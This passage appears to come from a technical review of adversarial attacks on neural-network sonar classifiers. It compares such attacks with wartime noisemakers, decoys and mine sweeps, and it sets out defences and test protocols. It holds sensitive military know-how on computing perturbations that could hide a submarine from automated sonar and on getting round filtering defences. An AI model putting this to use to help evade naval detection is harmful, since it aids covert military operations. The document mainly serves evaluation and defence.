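No tank, lake or sea trial of an adversarial signal against a sonar classifier appears to have been published in English or Chinese as of October 2026. The attacks that Aubard and colleagues list in their 2024 review are all digital. Navies may have run secret trials, so the lack of published trials does not show that the attack fails.

The research organisation RAND has urged the US Department of Defense to judge adversarial attacks by their operational feasibility and likely real-world effects. A sonar trial could start in a tank, but tanks are too small for low frequencies at full scale, since the wavelength at 300 Hz is 5 m. Researchers could instead play all the sounds 50 times faster and slow the recording down afterward, so that 300 Hz becomes 15 kHz and a 10 m path represents 500 m. This would test whether the signal survives reflections and small errors in position,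 but not real sea noise or a real low-frequency transducer.

In a lake or at sea, the same ship should pass the same hydrophone repeatedly, in random order, under these conditions:

| What is in the water | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ship alone | Whether the classifier recognises the ship at this site |
| Ship and computed signal | The errors under attack |
| Ship and the computed signal played backward | The effect of the same frequencies and energy without the calculated order |
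| Ship and random noise with the same spectrum | The effect of extra noise |
| Emitter alone | The signal's received level, and whether the classifier reports a vessel |

The first condition is essential because a classifier that already fails at the trial site would make any signal look effective. If the backward signal works as well as the forward one, the attack relies on its overall spectrum, and much simpler noise might work equally well.

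The team should fix the classifier and the signal before the first pass, and start the signal at random moments. They should place the hydrophone at a position the optimiser never used, and log both vessels' positions and speeds, as well as the sound speed at several depths. For every pass, they should report the received levels of the ship and the signal in each frequency band. At least one test should use a classifier that the attacker has never had.

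Reports of an attack's success should count passes as well as clips. A ten-minute pass yields 60 ten-second clips, but they all share the same ship, path and afternoon's water conditions. If the signal works on five out of five passes, the true success rate could still be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. Twenty out of twenty would raise that lower limit to 86%, for that ship at that site.

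## Comparing attacks with acoustic decoys and signature emulators

Navies used false sound to deceive acoustic sensors decades before anyone trained a neural network on ship noise. Most of their devices are far louder than computed perturbations, and some work without any knowledge of the sensor. Anyone considering an adversarial attack at sea would have to ask whether a decoy could do the same job.

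### Noisemakers against the acoustic torpedo

In September 1943 German submarines began firing the T-5, a torpedo that steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers. The chapter *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* in Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946) covers the Allied response. Escort ships towed a noisemaker about 200 yards behind them. It was made of parallel steel bars or pipes that knocked together in the rushing water. *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a history of American torpedo decoys, traces the design to gear for sweeping acoustic mines.

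The T-5 torpedo had two hydrophones and turned toward whichever side was louder. It did not distinguish ships from other sources of noise, so a loud enough noise astern of the ship would draw it away. American analysts calculated that the noisemaker had to be about 12 dB louder than the ship. Their best noisemaker, the FXR Mk 4, was 20 to 25 dB louder than a destroyer escort at 5 kHz and about 30 dB louder at 27.5 kHz, where the T-5 turned out to be most sensitive.

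Even with a noisemaker that loud, the designers needed to know from which directions the torpedo could detect sound. If it couldn't detect sound from behind, it would pass over the noisemaker and carry on to the ship ahead. The British suspected this and towed two noisemakers side by side, so that the second could recapture a torpedo that had passed the first. The Americans at first assumed that the torpedo detected sound equally well in all directions, and a prisoner's false report about its hydrophones seemed to confirm this.

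American engineers later reconstructed the nose of an earlier torpedo, the T-4, from another prisoner's description. The reconstructed nose's sensitivity fell by no more than 28 dB in any direction. After the US Navy captured two T-5s in June 1944, their measured sensitivity was found to fall by 42 dB astern. In machine learning terms, the reconstructed nose was a surrogate whose results did not fully transfer to the target.

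The noisemaker nevertheless gave good protection in 20 test runs with the captured torpedoes, because they swerved widely as they approached it. Engineers explained this only after the war. With ship noise, a difference of 2 to 3 dB between the two channels was enough to turn the rudder. The clatter of the pipes had sharper peaks, and at high levels it raised the necessary difference to over 12 dB. The noisemaker had accidentally triggered a fault in the torpedo's electronics, making it about the closest recorded wartime parallel to an adversarial perturbation.

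The number of ships the noisemakers saved is uncertain. The analysts counted 51 probable T-5 hits by the end of the war in Europe, seven of them on escorts towing noisemakers, but had few records of misses. Gregory's *Surface Ships defences*, a page on a personal history website, cites German records of 464 acoustic torpedoes fired and 77 hits. This is a hit rate of 17%, but the misses include duds as well as any torpedoes that noisemakers drew away. The noise interfered with the escort's own sonar and warned the submarine that a ship was coming.

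### Jammers, bubbles and false submarines

The *UCDWR completion report* of the University of California Division of War Research, a wartime laboratory in San Diego, describes several devices meant to help American submarines in the Pacific escape ships hunting them with sonar. The NAC beacon hung in the water for about 15 minutes and swept a tone through the hunter's sonar band four times a second. One beacon was generally not enough to break contact, and success depended on where the crew placed several. An experimental companion, X-NAG, produced noise at audible frequencies. A good operator could still hear the submarine through it, but at much shorter range.

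A third beacon, NAH, recorded the hunter's ping on a magnetic disk and used the recording to tune its transmission, so it wasted no power on frequencies the hunter was not using.

The laboratory called its self-propelled NAD devices "true decoys rather than jammers". The smallest, NAD-3, used motor-driven hammers to imitate gear whine and the beat of a propeller. NAD-6 swam out of a torpedo tube and ran at four knots for about 20 minutes, covering 2.5 km. It also returned echoes when pinged by sonar, and hunters could detect them at about the same maximum range as a real submarine's. NAD-10 produced its noise electronically, with controls for the propeller beat and for the pitch and loudness of the gear whine, which makes it an early signature emulator.

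German submarines had carried a simpler decoy, called Bold, since 1942. It was a canister of calcium hydride, which reacts with seawater to produce a cloud of hydrogen bubbles that reflected sonar pulses. A submarine approaching at four knots raises the pitch of a 20 kHz echo by about 55 Hz, so an operator could distinguish it from a cloud that only drifted with the water. A self-propelled decoy removes that clue because it moves through the water as a submarine does.

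Bubbles can also muffle a ship. Sternhell and Thorndike report that bubbles around the propellers at best halved the range at which a torpedo could home, equivalent to a 6 dB reduction under spherical spreading. Slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the range to about a fifth, equivalent to 14 dB, but made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes.

### Decoys in service

The US Navy's AN/SLQ-25, known as Nixie, descends directly from the towed noisemakers. According to *AN/SLQ-25 NIXIE*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), equipment on the ship generates a signal and sends it down the tow cable to an underwater loudspeaker. Boeing (2015), whose subsidiary made the system, says that Nixie mimics a ship's acoustic signature and that all US Navy combatant ships and more than 20 other naval forces use it. Citizendium's *SLQ-25* describes an echo repeater, which receives the torpedo's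 pings and returns them amplified. The descriptions are compatible, since some torpedoes only listen and others send out pings.

An echo repeater has to match or exceed the echo of the ship it protects. If a torpedo's ping has a source level of 220 dB and loses 60 dB over 1 km, it reaches the ship at 160 dB. If the ship's target strength, which measures how well it reflects sound, is 15 dB, the ship acts like a source of 175 dB. A repeater at the same distance needs about 2.5 watts of sound power to match that. When the torpedo is only 100 m away, the ping arrives 20 dB stronger, so the repeater needs about 250 watts. A repeater that can't produce that much power will seem to become a weaker reflector as the torpedo approaches.

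The US Navy has also tried to destroy incoming torpedoes with small torpedoes. Forecast International's *Only Thing Sailors Seem to Hate More Than Sharks is Torpedoes* (2023) reports that the Navy stopped developing that system around September 2019 because of poor performance, but it kept investing in decoys. NAVSEA's *Navy Completes Lightweight Torpedo Defense Mission Module Testing* (2018) describes sea tests of a lighter towed decoy similar to Nixie, and Military & Aerospace Electronics reports a $186.4 million contract for a newer version of Nixie, the AN/SLQ-25E.

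The US Navy's Mobile Submarine Simulator, a more elaborate emulator in service from 1976 until the mid-1990s, returned sonar echoes and played a recorded signature very similar to that of the submarine that launched it. Navies also train with small expendable vehicles that can imitate an enemy submarine. *Underwater Acoustic Testing*, a page by the manufacturer Data Physics, also lists towed and fixed targets and equipment that adds sound to a real vessel's signature.

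### Sweeping mines by imitating ships

An influence mine fires when its sensors detect a passing ship from the noise it makes, the magnetic field of its hull, the change in water pressure beneath it, or a combination of these. *Mechanical Minesweeping*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, explains that an influence sweep sets off these mines by simulating a ship's signature.

If the sweeping crew knows the mine's settings, perhaps from a captured example, it can produce exactly the signal the mine is set to detect. Engineers call this mine setting mode. The signal need not resemble a ship in any other way. If the mine is set to respond to a certain sound level and a certain magnetic change, a crude sound source and a crude magnetic source will be enough.

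In target simulation mode, the crew uses the sweep to reproduce the magnetic and acoustic signature of the ship that is going to use the channel, so it doesn't need to know the mines' settings. Any mine that would fire at the ship should also fire at the sweep. If the imitation is good, the channel is then safe for that ship, though not necessarily for a larger one. H. Henriksen's *The Shift in Mine Warfare*, by a maker of mine countermeasure equipment, argues that sweeping is becoming more important again as mines become more sophisticated, and gives the example of a sweep that mimics a large container ship.

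Mine setting mode resembles a white-box attack because both start from the sensor's decision rule. Target simulation resembles a black-box attack because the rule is unknown, but a black-box attacker looks for the classifier's faults, whereas the minesweeper relies on the mine working properly, since a useful mine has to accept real ships as targets. The minesweeper also gets poor feedback. An explosion shows that the mine accepted the signal, but if nothing explodes, there may be no mine, the mine may have rejected the signal, or it may be set to let several ships pass first.

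The imitation must cover everything the mine measures. *Combination Minesweeping*, from the same manual, says that no sweep at the time could simulate a ship's pressure signature, so a mine that checked pressure could reject the sweep no matter how good its sound was.

Even the sound is hard to copy. *SIRAMIS Preliminary analysis of acoustic and seismic ship signatures* (2024) points out that a recording can hardly count as the ship's own signature. The recording includes multipath from the site where it was made, and an emulator that replays it adds multipath from its own site. Size also matters at close range. If a 200 m ship passes over a mine at 5 m/s, its bow and stern pass 40 seconds apart, while a compact sweep sounds like a single passing source.

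### Masking, emulation and perturbation

These devices differ in what they do to the evidence that reaches the sensor. For a received sound s, the evidence for a submarine is the likelihood ratio

Λ(s) = p(s | submarine) / p(s | no submarine).

A perfect classifier in this sense computes both probabilities exactly. It can still be wrong, because it uses only the sound. If a submarine is as likely to be present as absent and Λ is 100, the probability that one is present is about 99%.

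Masking brings Λ closer to 1. The submarine is still there, but the sound is now nearly as likely without a submarine as with one, so the perfect classifier can only rely on how common submarines are.

Emulation makes Λ large when no submarine is present, or makes one kind of vessel sound like another. This false evidence may mislead even a perfect classifier. If the area is known to contain one submarine and three decoys that sound identical to it, the classifier can only give each contact a 25% chance of being the submarine.

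An adversarial perturbation leaves Λ near 100 while the network's estimate drops to, say, 5%. The recording still contains the evidence, and the error comes from a fault in the network.

The same device can fall into different categories depending on the sensor. The towed pipes emulated a ship poorly, since a person would recognise them as clattering metal, but they worked against the torpedo because its rule was so simple. Against the escort's own sonar, the same noise acted as masking.

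A perturbation can also mask the target if it is strong enough. The random-noise control described earlier helps to separate the two effects.

### A decoy tuned against one network

Suppose engineers build a submarine emulator and then adjust its sound until a particular neural network classifies it as a submarine with near certainty. The adjustment may have made the sound more like a submarine, or it may have exploited a fault in the network. A tester can find out which by playing the original and adjusted sounds to other judges. The figures below are invented and show the share of clips each judge labels as a submarine.

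| Judge | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The network used for tuning | 60% | 95% |
| A second network, trained on other recordings | 58% | 63% |
| Sonar operators | 55% | 54% |

The original 60% probably comes mostly from emulation, because the results for both networks and the operators were roughly the same. Tuning adds 35 points on the first network, five on the second and none with the operators, so most of that gain comes from exploiting the first network. If tuning had corrected an unrealistic propeller beat, all three figures should have risen.

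A second network alone is not enough, because two networks can share a fault, as the transfer results of Tian and colleagues show. Human listeners are also a useful check, but they may miss a real difference that a better classifier would find.

The number of adjustable values also matters. An engineer who can change only the three settings of a NAD-10 can do little to exploit a network except make odd combinations of beat and whine. Being able to set every pressure value in the waveform gives the engineer far more ways to exploit it.

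### Loudness, knowledge and lifespan

| | Masking | Emulation | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Masking noise must compete with the target's sound; bubbles weaken that sound instead | Usually as loud as the imitated vessel, or louder | 20 dB or more below the target in the best simulated examples |
| Knowledge required | The sensor's frequency band, and often its position | The signature of the imitated vessel | The network or a useful surrogate, the target's sound and the range of likely channels |
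| Tolerance of position error | Moderate, and lower against directional sonar | High, if the decoy moves like a vessel | Very low for cancelling tones, much higher for added energy |
| Effect on human operators | They notice the interference but may lose the target | It may deceive them too | They should still recognise the target |
| After retraining | Lost evidence stays lost | Works unless the network learns a real difference | May stop working without the attacker knowing |

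Decoys and adversarial signals can differ greatly in loudness. The FXR Mk 4 decoy was 20 to 30 dB louder than its ship, while signals in the simulated attack by Bassett and colleagues could be some 20 dB quieter than the submarine. But a quieter signal saves a useful amount of power only when the target is loud. Imitating a 195 dB tanker takes about 250 watts of sound power, while a perturbation 20 dB weaker from the same distance takes 2.5 watts. Imitating a 140 dB fishing vessel takes less than a milliwatt, so power is hardly a reason to prefer a perturbation in that case.

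A decoy tolerates position errors because it is a separate target and doesn't have to line up with another vessel's sound. Sternhell and Thorndike found that towing the noisemaker at 400 yards instead of 200 would only slightly improve protection, while towing it closer than 200 yards would make direct hits markedly more likely. An error of a few metres therefore hardly matters for a decoy, but at 300 Hz it can reverse the effect of a cancelling tone. Emulators need less precision than a cancelling tone, but their course, depth and speed must stay believable for longer. An observer who keeps tracking a NAD-6 will find that the supposed submarine disappears after about 20 minutes.

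With enough decoy recordings, retraining can teach a network to recognize a decoy by a difference in its sound, such as a missing weak shaft line. Retraining can't separate a decoy from a real target if the received sounds are identical, though other sensors or a longer track might. A perturbation leaves the defender more usable information, because the signal still contains evidence of the target's true class.

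### Neural networks tested on decoys and synthetic noise

Published results on decoy recognition are difficult to check. NextGen Defense reports a Chinese study in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* whose system for high-speed torpedoes separated real targets from decoys with 92.2% average accuracy. Asianet Newsable describes what appears to be the same work. The researchers simulated the behaviour of real and false submarines using classified data from torpedo test ranges. They then used a generative adversarial network to produce more decoy signals and a convolutional network to classify pictures of the signals' frequency content.

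When decoys outnumber submarines, a classifier with 92.2% accuracy can still mislabel many decoys as submarines. With one submarine and four decoys, and the same error rate for both, a contact labelled "submarine" is real only about 75% of the time. The press accounts also do not establish that the system was tested on physical decoys absent from its training data. If the same generator supplied the training and test decoys, the classifier could have learned to recognise patterns specific to that generator.

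The generator may also produce tuned decoys. It learns to make signals that a second network accepts, so it may exploit that network's faults instead of making the signals more realistic. Researchers could test this by playing the signals to sonar operators and to networks that were not used in training.

In active sonar, an echo's duration and angular width can help a network distinguish a submarine from a decoy. A 100 m submarine seen end-on spreads a ping's echo over about 133 milliseconds, while a simple repeater returns one copy. A better decoy can imitate this spread by returning several delayed copies. Seen from the side at a range of 1 km, the submarine also covers nearly 6° of bearing, which a single small device can't easily reproduce.

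A decoy designer needs to know whether a network trained on real vessels accepts a synthetic sound as genuine when it can also reject it. Work on synthetic signatures for passive sonar mostly tests something else. *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for example, compares 14 networks on real and generated signals from sources such as underwater vehicles, surface vessels and fast motorboats. Such a comparison can show whether networks assign the signals to the right class of vessel.

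*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* cites a claim that models trained on 90% synthetic and 10% real data matched models trained on real data alone. The claim concerns underwater signals in general and is not evidence about ship noise. Even synthetic ship noise that works well as training data might not work as a decoy, because a network can learn a propeller rhythm from a sound that any operator would recognise as artificial.

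Researchers could use the simulated channels of Sun and colleagues to test emulators directly, sending a ship model and its imitation through the same simulated water and repeating the comparison under different conditions. No published study appears to have compared a decoy, a masking noise and a computed perturbation on the same sonar network.

### Whether decoys make small perturbations unnecessary

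The case for decoys is strong in torpedo defence. The crew has minutes to save the ship and gains little from being subtle. A loud decoy doesn't require access to the torpedo's software, although the wartime experience shows that knowing how the torpedo detects sound helps a great deal. Many navies already have the equipment. A false target may also deceive the people controlling a wire-guided torpedo.

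Perturbations are more useful when a submarine needs to pass an unattended hydrophone undetected. A perturbation that makes the network classify the submarine as background noise creates no contact. A loud decoy can draw attention away from the submarine, but it also alerts the defender. Even a quiet emulator that makes the submarine sound like a fishing boat creates a contact, which the defender can check against radar or AIS.

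Automation makes an attack that fools a classifier but not a human listener more useful to the attacker. One person would need about 430 eight-hour days to listen to UniqueShip's 3,437 hours of recordings, and a network of hydrophones can record that much quickly. If people listen only to the clips that a classifier flags, they may never hear the submarine, even if they would easily recognize it. The defender could still find it later by keeping the recordings and running a different classifier on them.

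This advantage would be hard for an attacker to gain, because they would need a useful copy of the classifier and a signal that works through unknown water, and they would have no way to tell whether the signal had worked. Masking or running more quietly also avoids creating a contact, and neither depends on a fault in one network. Together, decoys and quieting do most of what a navy would want from a perturbation, and there is far better evidence that they work.

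Networks that learn to reject decoys could give decoy makers a reason to tune their signals against classifiers. An emulator is already loud and does not need to align with another vessel's sound, so it avoids some of the hardest problems of a faint perturbation. Tuned decoys therefore seem a more likely first use of adversarial methods at sea than barely audible signals, although there is no public evidence that any navy has built such a decoy.

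## Defending a classifier and testing the defence

Most defences for neural networks come from research on photographs and speech. An evaluator can try them with only the classifier and its recordings, so they are the natural place to start. Defences that use an array, several hydrophones or a human operator take longer to set up, but some are harder for an attacker to bypass.

### Adversarial training

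In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked clips. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where E is the average over the training clips. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so developers approximate it with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. Each step costs about as much computing as a step of ordinary training, so training with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as long.

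The network learns to withstand only the kinds of change that the inner attack produces. If the developer limits the change in each spectrogram cell to 0.6 dB, training does not prepare the network for a loud tone in a single band. Some protection can extend to similar attacks. The direction-finding defence in *T-ADD* withstood an iterative attack with momentum that was not used in training, though that attack is closely related to PGD.

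Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean recordings. A faint machinery line may raise a few cells by only 0.3 dB, and a network that must withstand changes of 0.6 dB can't rely on it. The whale-call classifier lost up to six percentage points of accuracy this way, and ROSAR's retrained detectors missed many more walls. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable, and a study of bird sounds found that accuracy rose.

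### Evidence from bird sounds

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained two networks on clear recordings of individual birds and tested them on continuous recordings from fixed stations. Moving a ship classifier to a new site changes its input in a similar way. One network, ConvNeXt, is a conventional convolutional model. The other, AudioProtoPNet, compares parts of a sound with typical patterns it has learned for each species.

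During adversarial training, the team altered each clip with one FGSM step that could change each spectrogram cell by up to 0.1 standard deviations. They also penalised any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and altered clips. They tested the network with ten-step PGD from one random starting point. The table gives accuracy on clean recordings as mean average precision over seven datasets, and robustness on a scale where 1 means the attack did no harm.

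| Measure | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean precision | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Robustness, change of 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Robustness, change of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Robustness, change of 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On unattacked recordings, the biggest improvement was from 0.25 to 0.32, for AudioProtoPNet on a dataset with heavy background noise and overlapping calls. Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings, but the rank correlation was only 0.43 across seven datasets and could easily be due to chance.

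The security result is poor, as both networks failed completely at a change of 0.05, half the size they had trained against. The one-step attack used in training is a likely cause, because a network can learn to resist a single FGSM step and still be vulnerable to a longer search. The test attack was modest, with ten steps from one starting point, so a stronger one might lower the 0.15 score further. If the spectrogram's standard deviation were 10 dB, the changes that produced that score would be only 0.1 dB per cell.

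The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Heinrich and colleagues also ran an attack that tried to disturb the network's internal features rather than raise its loss. Against that attack, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.56 at a change of 0.05 with adversarial training, up from 0.02 with ordinary training. Testing with only this attack would have made the adversarially trained network seem fairly secure.

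Heinrich and colleagues warn that the benefits may not carry over to other kinds of audio, such as the machine sounds used to detect faults, which resemble ship noise more closely than birdsong does.

A related method for ship noise uses random perturbations instead of calculated ones. *Advancing underwater acoustic target recognition via adaptive data pruning and smoothness-inducing regularization* penalised differences between a network's outputs for clean and noisy copies of a clip. Accuracy on ShipsEar rose from 77.14% to 82.76%, and to 88.79% when the method also removed near-duplicate training clips. The study measured only ordinary accuracy, so it gives no evidence of resistance to attacks.

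### Filtering the input

A developer can defend a classifier without changing the network by processing each recording before classification. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for robots, lists compression, smoothing, coarser rounding of values and downsampling among the methods for speech. It also describes AudioPure, which uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version of the sound.

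All of these methods assume that the perturbation lies in detail that the classifier doesn't need, which isn't true if the perturbation is strong enough. *IO-RAE* (2026), which alters speech to keep its content private, reports that its perturbations misled speech recognisers almost every time, even after smoothing, low-pass filtering, rounding, and MP3 or Opus compression. It attributes this partly to using stronger perturbations than usual, which the owner of the recording can later remove.

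The closest published underwater test of filtering is the blur applied to the whale-call spectrograms. Filtering might help less against a signal computed for the sea, because the attacker has already had to remove the parts that would not survive propagation. A filter can still demand more of the attacker's equipment. If the classifier discards everything above 1 kHz, an attacker who had planned to transmit at 4 kHz must move down to 1 kHz or below, where a transducer has to displace at least 16 times as much water to produce the same level. However, a classifier that would otherwise use frequencies up to 8 kHz loses about two-thirds of its range on the Mel scale.

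### A filter that hides the gradient

A filter that gives no protection can still pass a poorly designed test. The earlier linear classifier gives each of 65,536 cells a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and its score for "tug" is 3 higher than its score for "tanker". By changing every cell by 0.06, FGSM can lower this lead by 3.9, which is enough to put "tanker" ahead.

Suppose the developer rounds each spectrogram cell to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a cell almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. FGSM multiplies its step size by the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, and returns the original spectrogram. Every such attack fails, and the tester reports an attack success rate of 0%.

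An attacker who knows about the rounding leaves it out when computing the gradient, then sends the altered spectrogram through the complete system. Raising a cell by 0.06 moves it past a rounding boundary about 60% of the time, which raises its rounded value by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.06. Over 65,536 cells, the lead falls by about 3.9, the same as without rounding.

| Change to the spectrogram | Lead of "tug" | Probability of "tug" |
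|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 95% |
| FGSM, with the gradient taken through the rounding | 3.0 | 95% |
| 0.06 in random directions | about 3.0 | 95% |
| FGSM, with the rounding left out of the gradient | −0.9 | 28% |

This is a simple adaptive attack. If the filter's settings are random, the attacker has to average the gradient over many settings instead. If the defence uses an audio codec, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation.

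The tester could have noticed the problem without knowing its cause. A white-box attack is probably not working properly if it lowers accuracy no more than random noise does, if perturbations computed on another network work better than those computed on the network itself, or if accuracy stays high no matter how large the perturbations are allowed to be.

### Ensembles, detectors and randomised smoothing

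An ensemble compares the labels of several networks, on the assumption that a perturbation won't fool all of them. The attacker can compute one perturbation against the whole group. Tian and colleagues did this in their transfer experiments, and their attack worked much less often on a network left out of the group. An ensemble is therefore more useful if the attacker can't obtain copies of its members.

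Treating disagreement among networks as a warning also produces false alarms. If three networks are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, all three are right on only 51% of clean clips, so the system would flag nearly half of those clips. Real networks tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces false alarms but also makes the networks easier to fool together.

A defender can use a detector of unusual inputs to flag attacked recordings. *Safety in Embodied AI* mentions a network trained on the MFCCs of clean and attacked speech, and a method that transcribes parts of a recording separately and compares the results with a transcript of the whole. These methods work only if an attack leaves a recognisable trace. An attacker who knows the detector can add its output to the loss and look for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector.

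Detectors that flag unusual recordings as possible attacks are difficult to tune at sea, because rain, a new shipping route or a pod of dolphins can also produce unusual recordings. A hydrophone that records continuously in ten-second clips produces 8,640 clips a day. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to deal with about 86 false alarms a day from that hydrophone alone.

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of a clip, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation smaller than

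R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of the perturbation here is the square root of its summed squares. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) is one of the works that apply the method to sound.

The guarantee is too small to help much against a transmitted signal. If p is 99%, R is 2.33σ. Five seconds of sound contain 80,000 values, so the size of the added noise is about 283σ. The guarantee covers only perturbations at least 42 dB weaker than that noise. If the noise is 10 dB below the ship, the perturbation must be at least 52 dB below the ship to be covered. The best simulated attacks used signals about 20 dB below the submarine. A smoothed classifier may resist stronger perturbations in practice, but the tester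 would have to measure this with attacks.

### Using bearings, other hydrophones and time

A sonar array can measure the direction of a sound, which a single recording doesn't contain, so the defender can classify the sound from each bearing separately. An attacker whose emitter is well to one side of the ship being classified must then move it closer to the ship's bearing or transmit more loudly. A submarine that carries the emitter on its own hull avoids this problem.

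A direction-finder that uses a neural network can also be a weak point. *T-ADD* found that adversarial training protected such networks much less well when there were two sources. A ship and a separate emitter count as two sources.

Hydrophones that are far apart are harder to fool at the same time. If the emitter is 150 m from the ship, its sound can arrive 100 milliseconds before the ship's at one hydrophone and 100 milliseconds after it at another. The attacker therefore needs one signal that works with different timings and through different channels, and must know roughly where all the hydrophones are.

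How much using several hydrophones helps depends on how the defender combines their reports. Suppose an attack succeeds at each of three hydrophones 30% of the time, independently. If one report of a submarine is enough to raise the alarm, an attacker can hide a submarine only 3% of the time. But under the same rule, an attacker can cause a false alarm 66% of the time. If the alarm requires two reports out of three, either attack succeeds 22% of the time.

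Another check compares the classifier's label with the ship's machinery. The shaft rate and number of blades from a DEMON analysis should fit the labelled vessel type and the measured speed. A perturbation that changes only the label leaves the real shaft and blade lines in place, where they can contradict the false label. To avoid this, the attacker has to hide the real lines and add believable false ones, which is close to building a signature emulator. The check is of little use for a distant ship whose lines are too weak to measure, and it may wrongly reject vessels with unusual machinery, such as electric underwater vehicles.

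Following a contact over time forces the attacker to succeed repeatedly. Suppose a submarine's pass spans 20 clips and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each one. If one detection raises the alarm, the submarine escapes only 12% of the time. Requiring two detections raises that to 39%, but it also reduces false alarms. If 1% of background clips produce a false detection, the chance of a false alarm in any 20 clips falls from 18% to 1.7%. These figures assume that clips are independent. The attacker's best response is therefore a signal that exploits the same fault in every clip, which would let the submarine escape much more often.

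A human operator can usually still recognise the ship, but only in recordings they hear. Checking a random 5% of the clips labelled as background takes about 72 minutes a day per hydrophone and gives a 64% chance of including at least one of the submarine's 20 clips. The attacker can't know which clips the operator will hear, so to defeat this check they would have to mask the submarine or make it quieter, enough that the operator can't recognise it either.

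All of these calculations rest on invented success rates, since nobody has published measurements of these defences in water.

### Insensitivity to range, depth and wind

The multi-task network that Xie and colleagues trained to disregard range, depth or wind is not a defence against adversarial attacks, though it resembles one. Its best version beat an ordinary network on ShipsEar by 3.6 percentage points, averaged over two runs, which is only three of the 84 segments in the test set.

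It is also unclear how insensitive the network became to recording conditions. The ship and condition tasks share only the first convolutional layer, with its normalisation and pooling. After training, the condition branch could still place a recording in the correct one of three depth classes 91% of the time and in the correct wind class 87% of the time, so information about depth and wind had clearly survived the shared layer.

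Xie and colleagues also compared the network's internal descriptions of one passenger ship, *Minho Uno*, in three recordings made under different conditions. Average similarity rose from 0.82 with an ordinary network to 0.89 with theirs. But all three recordings appear in the published training list, so this doesn't show that the improvement would extend to ships the network wasn't trained on.

A classifier that was completely insensitive to range, depth and wind could still be vulnerable to attack. These conditions alter the network's 478,800 input cells in a limited number of patterns. If a linear classifier were unaffected by 100 such patterns, an attacker would still have 478,700 independent ways of changing the input. The attacker would look for the change that affects the score most, whether or not it ever occurs at sea.

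The study also covered only ships within 350 m, in water no more than 20 m deep. Running PGD with the same budget on the multi-task network and its baseline would show whether the multi-task training helps against attacks.

### Whether land defences fail under water

*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, a survey from March 2026, states that defences developed on land "often fail in underwater contexts". It gives three reasons, but no experiment or reference for any of them. Two of the works it cites nearby are surveys of security in underwater communication. The survey's figures for performance losses, including a 40% increase in false positives, concern natural disturbances, not failed defences.

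Its first reason is that adversarial training needs representative attack examples, which are difficult to generate for underwater sound. This is true of examples recorded at sea, but simulated ones are easier to produce. Bassett and colleagues could compute a gradient through their simulated water in about 0.15 seconds, so ten-step attacks on 7,000 training clips would take about three hours per round of training. It is harder to know whether the simulation resembles the sea closely enough.

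The survey also argues that underwater propagation is so complex that it invalidates the assumption of bounded perturbations behind certified defences. This overstates the problem for an added sound. The sound reaches the hydrophone as an addition to the waveform whatever route it takes, so a limit on its received level still makes sense. The randomised-smoothing guarantee would remain valid but cover very little. The objection is stronger for active sonar, where reshaping or coating an object can greatly change its echo.

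The remaining reason is that changing conditions confuse detectors based on statistical properties. This is plausible for the same reason that such detectors produce many false alarms, but how often it happens is still unknown. The survey's claim is best treated as a hypothesis, and the poor robustness in the bird-sound study suggests that some of these defences are also weak on land.

### Testing a defence

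1. Fix the budget in received level. State how far the perturbation is below the ship at the hydrophone in each frequency band, and test several values, such as 30, 20 and 10 dB. Measure it after the simulated channel and before any scaling of the clip. The defended and undefended classifiers must face the same budgets.

2. Send the noise control through the defence as well. Suppose accuracy is 60% under attack and 62% with random noise of the same received level and spectrum. Either the defence has removed nearly all the benefit of calculating the perturbation, or the attack has malfunctioned. The next step should show which.

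3. Run an adaptive attack on the complete system, including its filters, detectors and rules for combining clips. Use many steps and several random starting points, and raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Add an attack that needs no gradients and one transferred from another network. Count a clip as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds against it.

4. Hold out a site. Set every threshold and tune every filter at one location, then repeat the clean test, the noise control and the attack at another. A detector that has learned the normal background of one harbour may flag half the recordings from the next.

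5. Report missed targets and false alarms separately, per pass and per day. Before comparing two defences, adjust their thresholds on clean recordings so that both produce the same number of false alarms. Otherwise a system can appear to resist attacks that hide submarines merely because it reports a submarine more readily, or appear to resist false alarms because it has stopped reporting difficult targets.
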